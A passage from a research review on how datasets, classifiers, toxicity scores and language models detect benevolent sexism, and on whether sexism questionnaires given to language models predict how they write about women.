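| Other | Waseem and Hovy's collection | 7,129 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Both programs did better on benevolent sexism than on hostile sexism, even though benevolent sexism is supposed to be harder to spot and its class had the fewest examples. The reason is how the tweets were collected, as shown in the second column of the table. The hostile and other tweets came from the same collection, so a program had to separate them by what they said. The benevolent tweets came from a search for a short list of phrases, so a program could score well by learning to recognise those phrases. After minor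 words were removed, the most frequent three-word sequences in the benevolent tweets included "think like man" and "without love woman".

The roughly 88,000 tweets that Jha and Mamidi rejected would have made a much better test. These tweets contained the same search phrases, but Jha and Mamidi did not judge them benevolently sexist. They included none of them in the "other" class, so the classifiers never had to distinguish "smart for a girl" from "a present for a girl".

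The study's best-known result is an F1 of 87% from a third program, FastText. Jha and Mamidi calculated this figure over all the tweets together, which makes it equivalent to accuracy. A program that labelled every tweet "other" would have scored about 71%. Jha and Mamidi acknowledged that their method favoured the search terms and had probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism, and they called their results a baseline for later work.

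Part of the dataset is no longer available because Jha and Mamidi published the tweets' identification numbers and not their text. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, could retrieve only 2,411 of the 7,210 benevolent entries. Most of the others were missing because users had deleted them or Twitter had suspended the accounts.

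The surviving entries included 631 unique tweets, so most of the missing entries were probably retweets, and the loss is smaller than it sounds. But Evans and colleagues decided that 631 were too few to use and dropped them, while keeping the hostile tweets. They therefore trained their detector with a dedicated set of hostile sexist tweets but no such set of benevolent ones.

### Relabelling the tweets

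Samory and colleagues doubted the original labels and had five crowdworkers relabel each tweet using the team's questionnaire-based codebook. A majority judged only 183 of 678 benevolent tweets (27%) to be sexist, compared with 278 of 678 hostile tweets (41%). The crowdworkers found sexism in eight of 678 tweets from the "other" class.

Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. In one tweet labelled benevolent, a woman refused to join #adaywithoutwomen because she was strong and didn't need attention. She was rejecting feminism, which has nothing to do with praising or protecting women. The tweet was probably mislabelled because of its hashtag.

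However, the new procedure could also miss benevolent sexism. The codebook has four categories for sexist content: expectations about how women should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsement of inequality, and denial of inequality or rejection of feminism. Benevolent sexism has no category of its own, though much of it would fit one of the first two. On the labelling form, crowdworkers were also told that a tweet was not sexist if it was "not a direct statement of sexist opinion". A compliment usually implies its assumption about women without stating it, so a crowdworker who followed this instruction would label many tweets that meet the criterion for benevolent sexism as not sexist.

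Crowdworkers also missed some benevolent sexism in questionnaire statements. Samory and colleagues had them label 764 statements whose correct labels were known from the questionnaires, and the majority was right about 743. Most of the 21 errors were on statements expressing benevolent sexism or sexism against men. The error rate was very low, but the statements were blunt, and people who miss benevolent sexism there will probably miss more of it in a joke or a greeting. The true number of benevolently sexist tweets among the 678 is therefore probably well above 183, though nobody knows by how much.

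To find out what classifiers had learned from such data, Samory and colleagues asked crowdworkers to edit sexist messages as little as possible so that they still made sense but were no longer sexist. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". A word-based classifier trained on benevolent, hostile and other tweets combined scored about 90% F1 on ordinary tweets. Its score fell below 70% when edited tweets replaced the ordinary non-sexist ones in the test.

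The weights that the classifier gave to individual words help to explain the drop. "Girl" and "man" counted as evidence of sexism, so an edited tweet that still contained them was more likely to be classified as sexist. "Love" and "happy" counted as evidence against sexism, probably because most of the benevolent tweets were labelled non-sexist in the relabelled data. These weights make the classifier poorly suited to detecting benevolent sexism, which often uses affectionate words.

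Adding edited tweets to the training data made the classifiers more robust and sometimes helped them on ordinary tweets too. The word "love" still counted as evidence that a tweet was not sexist. Even the best model, a neural network called BERT trained on all the collections, had particular trouble with sexist tweets from the benevolent set.

### Tone and content

Many websites moderate comments with a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how rude or abusive a text is. Samory and colleagues tested the score from Perspective, a widely used tool from Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw, as a detector of sexism. On every collection of tweets, it did worse than all the other methods, including a crude rule that labelled a text sexist whenever it contained a gendered word such as "mother" or "waitress".

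Using a toxicity score as a detector means choosing a threshold and flagging everything above it. Within the benevolent collection, sexist tweets scored higher than non-sexist ones, but they scored lower than the non-sexist tweets in the hostile collection, many of which abused contestants on an Australian cooking show without mentioning their sex. If a harmless compliment scores 0.1, a sexist compliment 0.3, and a furious but non-sexist rant about a cook 0.7, any threshold low enough to flag the sexist compliment also flags the rant.

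A more accurate toxicity classifier would not solve this problem. Careful raters would correctly give the paragraph about Anna's gentle heart the lowest possible score for rudeness. The sexism is in what the paragraph assumes about women, which a writer can express rudely, neutrally or kindly. A toxicity score can therefore help find sexist insults, but a low score is not evidence that a text is free of sexism.

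A company that uses toxicity scores to filter its models' training data or outputs would remove much of the hostile sexism but leave nearly all of the benevolent kind. It could then report lower toxicity and believe that it had dealt with sexism.

Sentiment is no better as a guide. Although 83% of the benevolent tweets were positive, *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* reports the opposite pattern in political speeches, where a sentiment classifier rated 77% of the benevolently sexist speeches as negative, not far below the 87% for hostile ones. A typical speech in the human-labelled sample ran to about 900 words, so an MP could spend one sentence on women's tenderness and the rest attacking a bill, and the classifier would mostly measure the attack. Long model outputs, such as appraisals that mix praise with criticism, could cause the same problem.

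### Where later schemes put benevolent sexism

Few later datasets give benevolent sexism its own label. In *Divided by discipline?*, a review of 48 studies published between 2012 and 2022, Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024) observe that researchers have mainly studied sexism as a kind of hate speech and have neglected its subtle, non-hostile forms. Researchers collecting hate speech have little reason to ask annotators to look for sexism in compliments.

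The most detailed labelling scheme in wide use comes from EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), the dataset for *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. It contains 20,000 comments from Reddit and from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Annotators first decided whether each comment was sexist, then assigned each sexist comment to one of four categories and one of eleven narrower types. Benevolent sexism belongs to the category "Animosity", alongside casual slurs and claims about inborn differences between the sexes.

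Two of the eleven types are close to benevolent sexism. "Backhanded gendered compliments" appear to praise women while belittling them or implying that they are inferior, and the definition includes the idea that women are frail or helpless. Its example, "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished", closely resembles items in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. "Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice" covers men who lecture women on things the women know more about. This type only partly overlaps with benevolent sexism, because a lecture can be contemptuous.

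Both types are very rare in the data. Of the 4,854 sexist comments in EDOS, 91 are backhanded compliments and 68 are condescending explanations or advice, together about 3%. That doesn't mean benevolent sexism is rare in general. The Reddit comments came from forums for groups such as incels and pick-up artists, where chivalry is unlikely to appear, and the team selected many of the comments to label using sexist keywords and Perspective scores. One of its selection methods may have caught some polite but sexist comments, since it picked comments on which Perspective and a sexism classifier strongly disagreed.

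In a competition to build classifiers for EDOS, the top macro-F1 was 0.87 for deciding whether a comment was sexist, 0.73 for the four categories and 0.56 for the eleven types. *Explaining Matters* later raised the eleven-type score by 4.1 points, to about 0.60, partly by having a language model write extra training examples from the definition of each type. This is sensible when there are only 64 backhanded compliments to train on, but the classifier then learns partly from examples that depend on how the language model applies the definition.

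An average over eleven types doesn't show how well a system detects any one of them. A separate score for backhanded compliments would not be very informative either, because the test set contains only 18, so finding one more would raise recall by almost six percentage points. The labels for those 18 are also uncertain. According to *Explaining Matters*, the three annotators never all agreed on the type, and in 15 cases they chose three different labels, so experts had to decide.

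The ten best systems all missed the same 100 or so of the 970 sexist comments in the test set, which gives a rough idea of the difficulty. These shared misses made up 12% of the Animosity category, 7% of open derogation and 17% of comments that deny or excuse discrimination, so benevolent sexism is not the only kind that systems overlook. Most Animosity comments are not benevolent, but when two of the organisers read through shared errors, they named seemingly positive comments and backhanded compliments as a common theme. One example was "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!"

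EXIST, a series of competitions that began with English and Spanish posts, divides sexism into five types: ideology and inequality, stereotyping and dominance, objectification, sexual violence, and other misogyny and violence. Benevolent sexism would mostly fall under stereotyping and dominance, which covers the idea that women are naturally suited to being tender wives and mothers. That type also covers the claim that men are superior, so a system could score well on it by detecting open insults while missing every sexist compliment.

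Image and video datasets also rarely label hostile and benevolent sexism separately. *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) compares ten such datasets, and only one, a set of memes, does so. Researchers who want to study benevolent sexism therefore usually have to relabel existing data or collect their own.

### Language models as detectors

Older classifiers learned to detect sexism from labelled examples, so they also learned the quirks of those examples. A large language model can instead work from a written definition, use context and, in principle, recognise implications. In an example from *Explaining Matters*, a language model analysed the sentence "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible" and identified the implication that most women are not sensible, despite the neutral wording.

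*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, mainly a historical study, provides the most direct test of how well such models detect benevolent sexism. Its main detector, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, processed 6,531 speeches that mentioned women and voting, classified 2,942 of them as being about women's political rights, and checked those for hostile and benevolent sexism. It was given up to five speeches before and after each one as well, and had to support every label with a quotation from the speech.

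Two researchers labelled a random sample of 300 speeches, which took each of them about 40 hours. They agreed poorly at first and settled their differences through discussion. Their final labels identified benevolent sexism in 54 speeches and hostile sexism in 28, with 16 speeches containing both. Claude flagged 32 speeches as benevolent and 14 as hostile. It was usually right when it flagged a speech (precision of 0.77 to 0.86), but it missed more than half of the sexist speeches (recall of 0.43 to 0.46).

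The published counts and agreement scores imply that Claude detected hostile and benevolent sexism at nearly the same rate, identifying 12 of the 28 hostile speeches and about two dozen of the 54 benevolent ones. The two rates differed more for other models. The table shows how well four models, given identical instructions, agreed with the final human labels.

| Model | Kappa for hostile sexism | Kappa for benevolent sexism |
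|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.38 |

DeepSeek V3 was the best of the four models at detecting hostile sexism and the worst at detecting benevolent sexism, so a researcher who compared them only on hostile sexism would have chosen the wrong one for detecting benevolent sexism. The sample had only 28 hostile speeches, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

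All four models agreed with the final labels for hostile sexism more than the two researchers had initially agreed with each other (0.30), and three of the four did so for benevolent sexism (0.27). The researchers' discussion had removed slips and hasty readings from the final labels, so the models' higher agreement doesn't show that they judge better than people. A fairer comparison would be with a third person who had not taken part in the discussion.

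The instructions may explain part of the low recall, because they defined benevolent sexism as attributing admired traits to women as a class *and* using those traits to justify restricting women's roles. A model that applied the second condition strictly would leave much chivalrous praise unflagged. Claude did not always do so. It flagged a 1992 speech in which Ian Paisley welcomed a woman as Speaker and said that "a woman has a tenderness that some males do not have". The sentence attributes a virtue to women, but Paisley was arguing for giving a woman more power. Changing the definition might raise recall considerably, but nobody has published results for the same speeches under several definitions.

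Low recall also affects the historical findings. Claude found sexism in 21% of the speeches that supported women's political rights and in 54% of those that opposed them. In the supporting speeches, the sexism was overwhelmingly benevolent. George Bowyer, for example, supported women's right to vote in 1867 but thought it "manifestly indecorous" for them to appear at the hustings. A detector's known errors can be used to correct its estimates:

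true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

Correcting for Claude's precision of 0.77 and recall of 0.45 raises the 21% to 36%, close to the 37.5% that the researchers found among supporting speeches in their own sample. The same correction raises the 54% for opposing speeches to 92%, but the researchers found sexism in only 77%. Claude must have made different kinds of errors in the two groups, perhaps because opponents were more direct.

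The main contrast holds because it also appears in the human labels. I am less sure about the trend over time. Hostile sexism fell from 60% of the sexist speeches in the late nineteenth century to under a third after 1929, while benevolent sexism remained common throughout. This trend could reflect a real change in what MPs were willing to say, but it could also partly reflect the model classifying modern English more accurately than Victorian English. A sample of 300 speeches is too small to measure recall separately for each period.

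Studies of more recent material also find that models miss subtle cases. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) had language models sort comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, into twelve categories. The best model had high precision in identifying harmful comments but lower recall, because it missed subtle harm and harm that depended on context, such as sarcasm. It still labelled more than 60% of the stereotyping comments correctly. The study did not separate flattering stereotypes from insulting ones, so its results don't show whether the model would have caught "this code is impressive for a girl".

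In *MuSeD* (De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues, 2025), which used 400 Spanish-language videos, models detected explicit sexism well but did poorly on implicit cases such as stereotypes, on which annotators also tended to disagree. *Beyond Binary Classification*, which used more than twice as many videos, found that models that process images and sound as well as text were competitive with human annotators at recognising nuanced forms of sexism. Better models or more detailed labels may explain the difference. Matching human annotators is also easier where they disagree with each other.

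The evidence on current models is limited. Stronger models have replaced all four models in the parliamentary study. The Arabic study described in the previous section suggests that a large model catches some benevolent comments that small ones miss, but it didn't measure the large model's recall on benevolent sexism.

Companies also sell or give away moderation models, which are classifiers built to flag harmful text. No published test appears to measure how well they detect benevolent sexism. They are likely to do badly, because their categories usually cover things like hate, harassment and threats, and the paragraph about Anna is none of these. A moderation model that passed that paragraph would be working correctly, but the result would not be evidence that the paragraph is free of sexism.

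### From tweets to chatbot replies

Nobody appears to have tested whether a detector of benevolent sexism trained on tweets also works on text written by language models. The closest evidence is from Samory and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on Jha and Mamidi's original labels scored 42% F1 on questionnaire statements. Their best model did better when trained on tweets alone or on tweets mixed with questionnaire statements, and it reached 63% when the mixed training data included edited examples. Even classifiers trained on the questionnaire statements scored only 72%.

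Questionnaire statements are in some ways more like chatbot replies than tweets are, because they are grammatical, polite and free of slang. A detector that does poorly on questionnaire statements will probably do poorly on chatbot replies too. Replies are in other ways even harder to classify, because a questionnaire statement makes its claim about women in one sentence, while a reply may only imply one by leaving something out. Detectors, like annotators, therefore need the user's request as well as the reply. A detector that classifies each reply separately will also miss any pattern that appears only across many replies.

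Language models that label text from a definition should handle these differences better than classifiers trained on tweets, because they don't rely on hashtags or search phrases and can read the request. But a model that tends to write phrases like "a woman's patience" may also fail to flag them when labelling text. Researchers could check for this by comparing how several models, and some people, label each model's output.

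The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common benevolent sexism is in the texts. Suppose a detector catches 45% of benevolently sexist texts and wrongly flags 3% of the others. In a collection like the parliamentary sample, where 18% of the texts are benevolently sexist, 77% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies were benevolently sexist, the same detector would correctly flag 45 out of 10,000 replies and wrongly flag 297, so only 13% of its flags would be correct.

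The same detector would also err in opposite directions. It would flag about 11% of the speeches, well below the true 18%, but 3.4% of the chatbot's replies, more than three times the true 1%. A researcher who knew the detector's error rates could correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

For the chatbot, that gives (0.034 − 0.03) ÷ (0.45 − 0.03), or about 1%. But the estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the researcher believed that rate was 2.5% when it was really 3%, the estimate would double to about 2%. Estimating a rare kind of text this way requires checking the detector on thousands of harmless replies, including many warm ones about women.

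A useful test set for chatbot replies could borrow the editing method from Samory and colleagues. Annotators would read each reply with the request that produced it, and edit the benevolently sexist ones just enough to remove the assumption about women while keeping the warmth. For example, they might change "Ruth has a woman's patience" to "Ruth has a surgeon's patience". A detector that responds to the sexism would flag only the first version. One that flagged both would be reacting to praise of a woman, and one that flagged neither would be missing the assumption.

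## Giving language models the sexism questionnaire

Annotators read slowly, and automatic detectors make many mistakes when benevolent sexism is rare. Another approach is to give a model the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI) and score its answers as psychologists score a person's. The questionnaire is short, so anyone with access to a model can run it in minutes. The score would help a developer if it stayed about the same when unimportant details of the questions changed, and if it predicted how the model writes about women.

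### From statement to score

A researcher sends the model an instruction, one statement such as "Women should be cherished and protected by men", and the questionnaire's six numbered answer choices. The instruction requires a numbered answer because models often hedge or decline when a statement is sensitive. A program then finds the number in the reply.

The researcher presents each statement on its own, so that earlier statements can't influence the answer, and repeats the questionnaire several times because a model's output varies. As with people, the researcher then reverses the scores for the six statements where agreement means less sexism, and averages the hostile and benevolent scores separately.

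Psychologists treat a person's agreement that men should protect women as evidence of an attitude, because people's answers to similar statements correlate with each other and with other things they think and do. A model's answer is only the rating that its training made likely in that context, and a stable view of women is just one of the things that could make a particular rating likely.

Another is a habit of agreeing. Each scale has eight ordinary statements and three reversed ones, so a model that answered 4 to everything would get the same score on both:

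(8 × 4 + 3 × 1) ÷ 11 ≈ 3.18

A model that picked numbers at random would average 2.5, which is close to what people score. A similar score could therefore come from a model whose answers have nothing to do with the statements.

The model's training text may also include the ASI. Psychologists have printed it in research papers since 1996, usually explaining that agreement indicates sexism, so a model could have learned which answers look good.

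Averaging models' answers is also a problem. Averaging makes sense for people because their answers form the pattern the theory predicts, with one hostile factor and one benevolent factor that has three parts. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models' answers to personality questionnaires did not reproduce the five-factor structure found in people's answers. Nobody appears to have checked whether models' answers to the ASI form the predicted pattern.

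A high score would matter even if it predicted nothing else, because a chatbot that strongly agrees when a user asks whether women need men's protection is endorsing benevolent sexism to that user. The questionnaire measures how a model responds to blunt claims like this one, but the score may not predict how benevolently sexist the model's letters, stories and advice are.

### Models that argue both sides

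An experiment with older models shows how much the wording of a prompt can affect what a model writes about sexism. In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) used 2,140 comments that annotators had labelled sexist, all from categories where the sexism is often implicit, such as backhanded compliments. They asked eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to explain why each comment was sexist and also why it was not. The explanations had to appeal to moral values such as care, equality, loyalty and authority.

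All eight models did both, and they defended even comments they had labelled sexist. Some defences were absurd, such as Llama 2's argument that a comment calling women "accessories" recognised "their value and worth as human beings". But human evaluators found 78% to 94% of the defences, depending on the model, at least somewhat helpful for understanding why someone might not consider the comment sexist. Claude 2, which Guo and colleagues tried at an earlier stage, declined to defend sexist comments.

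The models generally wrote better criticisms than defences. To test whether safety training explained this, Guo and colleagues had the models argue both sides about comments that were *not* sexist. Arguing that a comment was sexist was again easier, so safety training alone can't explain the difference.

A model that can argue either side may still have a stable tendency for a questionnaire to measure, just as a barrister can argue either side and still have an opinion. Guo and colleagues told the models which side to take, whereas the ASI lets them choose their answers. Their experiment does show that a low ASI score doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid sexist text, because a user can ask for it.

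### GPT-4's two scores

The clearest separate scores for hostile and benevolent sexism come from GPT-4, an old model. In *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024) gave it the ASI at three temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). They aimed for five complete sets of answers at each temperature and allowed up to 50 attempts, because GPT-4 sometimes replied that it was only a machine and couldn't answer. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

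| Temperature | Benevolent sexism | Hostile sexism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.33 (0.12) | 2.11 (0.31) |
| 0.5 | 2.62 (0.29) | 2.51 (0.15) |
| 1.0 | 3.20 (0.53) | 3.04 (1.00) |

People averaged between 2.0 and 2.5, so GPT-4 looked about average at the lowest temperature and somewhat more sexist than average at the highest. The benevolent score was higher at every temperature, but the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

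Barua and colleagues were puzzled that randomness raised the average, since random errors should push answers up as often as down. They suggest, without claiming evidence, that a higher temperature weakens the restraint that developers trained into the model. Pure guessing would bring the scores toward 2.5, so it can't explain scores above 3. A growing tendency to agree could, since a model that answers 4 to every statement scores 3.18 on both scales, close to GPT-4's 3.20 and 3.04. The answers to reversed statements such as "Men are complete without women" would show which explanation is right, because a more sexist model would reject that statement and a merely more agreeable one would accept it.

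### How stable the answers are

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, by Jana Jung and colleagues, is the most thorough test of the ASI on language models. The first version, from October 2025, covered 13 models, and the version published in March 2026 covered 17. They ranged from Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. All date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models have since appeared.

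The researchers ran everything five times, then changed the prompts in three ways that should make little difference. They reworded the statements, reversed the order of the answers so that "strongly agree" came first, and ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". For each change, they calculated the share of answers that stayed exactly the same. The table gives the ASI results for seven of the models.

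| Model | Reworded statements | Reversed answer order | Changed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Reversing the order of the answer options changed the answers most. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers, close to the 17% expected from choosing at random among six options. Such a model may be choosing partly by position in the list. A model that always picked the first option would score 1.36 on each scale if "strongly disagree" came first and 3.64 if "strongly agree" came first, so the order would determine whether it looked egalitarian or sexist.

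Answer order was mostly a problem for small models. Eleven of the 17 models kept at least 70% of their ASI answers when the order changed. The six that did worse all have 12 billion or fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size). A developer testing a large model has less reason to worry about answer order, though averaging the results of both orders takes very little extra work.

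The measure is also strict, because it counts a move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" the same as a move to "strongly agree". A model could change most of its answers by one step and still get nearly the same score. Some answers would also change between runs even if the prompt stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed more of its answers when the punctuation changed than when the order was reversed, probably because of this randomness.

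Rewording is harder to interpret, because some of the new statements differ in meaning. "Women should be cherished and protected by men" became "Men should provide a safe and nurturing environment for women", which many people could accept as a point about safety. The new version of "A good woman should be set on a pedestal by her man" ends with "her partner" and doesn't mention a man. A careful respondent might answer the original and reworded statements differently.

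Jung and colleagues therefore compared the models with 144 Americans who answered both versions. Most models stayed within the human range, but the test was lenient. A model failed only if it fell below a cut-off for unusually inconsistent people, so it could pass while being less consistent than three-quarters of the participants. High consistency isn't always a good sign. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the two most consistent models under rewording but one of the least consistent under reversal, which would be expected if it often chose answers by their position, regardless of the statement.

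### Links with other questionnaires

A test of sexism should correlate with tests of related attitudes, which psychologists call convergent validity. Jung and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire on racism toward Black Americans and one on moral values. The correlations were roughly what they expected from studies of people. ASI scores correlated with racism at 0.47, and benevolent sexism correlated with respect for authority at 0.43. Hostile sexism had a weak negative correlation with valuing fairness.

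These results are less reassuring than they look. With 17 models, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and several of the models are closely related and trained by the same company. The authority scale also includes the statement that men and women have different roles to play in society. This is very close to what the ASI measures, so some of the correlation with benevolent sexism comes from overlap between the questions.

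Another, simpler explanation for the correlation with racism is that models differ in how firmly they reject any controversial statement about a social group. A model trained to reject such statements will score lower on both questionnaires than one without that training, even if neither score is related to how the model treats women or Black people in other tasks.

### Test scores and reference letters

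Ecological validity, or how well a test score predicts behaviour in realistic tasks, matters most to anyone who wants to use the ASI instead of reading a model's output. Jung and colleagues had each model write reference letters for a woman called Kelly and a man called Joseph. They varied the candidate's age and occupation to get 24 letters for each name, and repeated the task five times. They then scored the letters by comparing how often words for qualities such as ability and warmth appeared in the letters for Kelly and for Joseph. A score of 1 means no difference, and higher scores mean more stereotyped wording.

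The researchers expected models with higher ASI scores to write more stereotyped letters, but the correlation was negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low ASI score but the highest letter score (1.75) of the 16 models compared (the seventeenth, Centaur, didn't follow the instructions well enough to be included). A company that chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to write references because of its low ASI score would have picked the model with the most stereotyped letters by this measure.

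The size of the negative correlation is uncertain. Jung and colleagues described the negative correlations for sexism and racism as moderate to strong in the first version of the study, which had fewer models, and as weak to strong in the later version. It is safer to conclude that a low ASI score did not predict fairer letters. The claim that it predicts worse letters needs much more evidence.

### Does safety training explain the mismatch?

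Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible because developers train models to reject openly sexist claims, and a request such as "write a letter for Kelly, a 40-year-old chef" does not resemble one.

Some evidence supports the first half of the explanation. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 406 questions with people's answers and found that the models leaned moderately toward the kinder or more socially desirable answer. (The "benevolence" in the title is unrelated to benevolent sexism.) The lean was stronger in larger models and in versions of Qwen 2.5 that had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests.

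In a German study of sexism, *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for yes-or-no answers to sexist and anti-sexist statements. They counted agreeing with a sexist statement or disagreeing with an anti-sexist one as a sexist answer. Every model scored low, with at most 7% sexist answers in any category. The two highest scorers were Occiglot, a European model, and a deliberately uncensored model. Gnadt and colleagues think both probably lacked safety training.

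The same models showed more bias when asked to write characters. Given a description such as "a person who works on a construction site", all eight produced a character of the stereotypical gender more than half the time. The uncensored model did so least often (58%), and a model called Euro, which gave very few sexist answers to the direct questions, did so most often (68%). Across the eight models, those that gave fewer sexist answers tended to write more stereotypical characters (a rank correlation of about −0.5). With only eight models this could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the result for reference letters.

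However, safety training alone doesn't fully explain a negative correlation. If it only lowered every model's questionnaire score without affecting its letters, the correlation would be near zero. There must be some other reason why the models that reject sexist statements most firmly also write more stereotyped letters.

Model size is one possible explanation, since larger models might be better both at giving the approved answer and at tailoring a letter to the person it describes, stereotypes included. In Jung and colleagues' test of racism, larger models within a family tended to score lower on the questionnaire but steer Black users more strongly toward poorer neighbourhoods. The evidence from letters is mixed. Letter scores rose steadily with size in the Gemma 3 family, from 1.42 to 1.59, but hardly changed in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama families.

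The German study also found that seven of the eight models gave more sexist answers about men than about women. Gnadt and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on protecting women and overlooked bias against men. But six of those seven agreed with sexist statements about men no more often than with sexist statements about women. The difference in these six came entirely from rejecting anti-sexist statements about men, which they did 11% to 19% of the time.

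Rejecting an anti-sexist statement is weak evidence of sexism. A model might answer "no" to an invented statement like "Men are just as gentle as women" because the claim is too sweeping. GPT-4o mini agreed with 7% of the sexist statements about men and 4% of those about women.

### Do numbered answers hide bias?

Jung and colleagues' other explanation is that a fixed list of answers distorts the result. People rarely ask a chatbot for a number from 0 to 5, and earlier research found that models' answers change when they can reply freely.

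Models can show bias even when they answer on a numbered scale. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models to rate from 1 to 7 whether it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 when the victim was a woman and 6.10 when the victim was a man.

Numbered answers to such an extreme question could not reveal any bias that three other models may have had, since Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time.

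The key difference between this test and the ASI is probably the comparison. Bolzoni and Capraro changed only the victim's gender and compared the answers, so no single question reveals that the test is about gender. An ASI statement is openly about gender, so a model can recognise it as sexist and reject it. If this is right, switching to free-text answers would not fix the questionnaire, because a model could reject "Women are too easily offended" as easily in a paragraph as with a number.

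### Problems with the letter test

The mismatch could also arise because the letter score is a poor measure of sexism. Half of the 16 models scored between 1.62 and 1.69, and a typical model's score varied by about as much from one run to the next, so the order of those eight is largely due to chance. Random error normally weakens a correlation without reversing it, but with so few models a positive correlation could turn negative by chance.

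A more specific fault in the word lists is that the list of communal words (words for warmth and care) includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her dedication" contains a communal word but "his dedication" doesn't. Two 300-word letters could differ only in their names and pronouns, with "her" 12 times in Kelly's, "his" ten times and "him" twice in Joseph's, and eight other communal words in each. The study's formula would give these letters a score of about 1.2 instead of 1, although the praise is identical.

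Pronouns could therefore account for a good part of every model's score. They could also affect the ranking, because a model that writes "her" where another repeats "Kelly" will appear more sexist.

Another weakness is that the researchers correlated a single ASI score, which combines hostile and benevolent answers, with a single letter score, which averages five groups of words. Ambivalent sexism theory predicts more narrowly that benevolent sexism should go with praising women for warmth, and the other answers and words in the combined scores could hide that link. To justify their expectation, Jung and colleagues cite a 2004 study of people by Barbara Masser and Dominic Abrams. That study was about how hostile sexism affects women applying for management jobs, so it gives little reason to expect benevolent scores to predict anything about letters.

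Reference letters are also only one task. A model might write fair references and still advise women against dangerous work. The ASI also has more statements about protection and romance than about women's virtues. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one task for each attitude and relied on composite scores. Their results are good evidence against trusting an ASI score without further checks, but some version of the questionnaire might still work.

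### Separating hostile from benevolent answers

No study published in 2026 appears to report separate hostile and benevolent scores for current models. Separate scores would help to test the explanation based on safety training. Hostile statements are obviously offensive, while "Women should be cherished and protected by men" may sound like good manners. If safety training lowers the scores by teaching models to avoid offence, it should lower hostile scores much more than benevolent ones. In 2024, GPT-4's benevolent scores were only slightly higher than its hostile ones.

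A model might also score low on benevolent sexism only because it has learned that "Women should be cherished and protected by men" is on a famous list of sexist statements. It could still write that a woman on an oil platform will be glad of the men around her. A high score might not reflect sexism, since agreement with the statement could come from a general view that everyone should cherish their partner. Researchers could check by also presenting "Men should be cherished and protected by women". Equal agreement with both would suggest a general approval of kindness, while agreement with only the original would suggest a belief about women.

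Researchers could then compare each component with a task that fits it: answers about protection with career and travel advice, answers about women's purity and morals with references and tributes, and answers about romance with love stories. They would need many more than 17 models, or many versions of the same model at different stages of training, to tell a real relationship from chance. Comparing versions would also show whether training that lowers a model's benevolent score changes the advice it gives.

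## Measuring how models describe women and men

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found that models with low scores on the sexism questionnaire did not write fairer reference letters, so measuring how a model describes women requires examining its writing. Most studies of this writing look for complementary gender differentiation. One warm letter about a woman can't show it, because the model might have written an equally warm letter about a man.

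### Paired prompts and the odds ratio

A researcher can ask a model for a reference letter for Anna, a site engineer with eight years' experience, and then make the same request for Andrew. The two prompts form a counterfactual pair because they differ only in the engineer's gender. The researcher requests many letters for each engineer, and adds other names, ages and jobs in case something about "Anna" is unusual.

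The researcher then compares how much communal language (warmth and care) and agentic language (ability, drive and leadership) the two sets contain. Word lists take the least effort but ignore context, so a simple list would count the "kind" in "the kind of engineer who takes charge" as warmth. A classifier trained on labelled sentences can use context, but it also learns its makers' idea of what "communal" means. Human coders can consider the whole letter, but they can read only a limited number of letters.

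Researchers often summarise word counts as an odds ratio. Suppose that the women's letters contain 5,000 descriptive words, of which 60 are communal, and that the men's letters contain 5,000, of which 20 are communal:

odds ratio = (60 ÷ 4,940) ÷ (20 ÷ 4,980) ≈ 3.0

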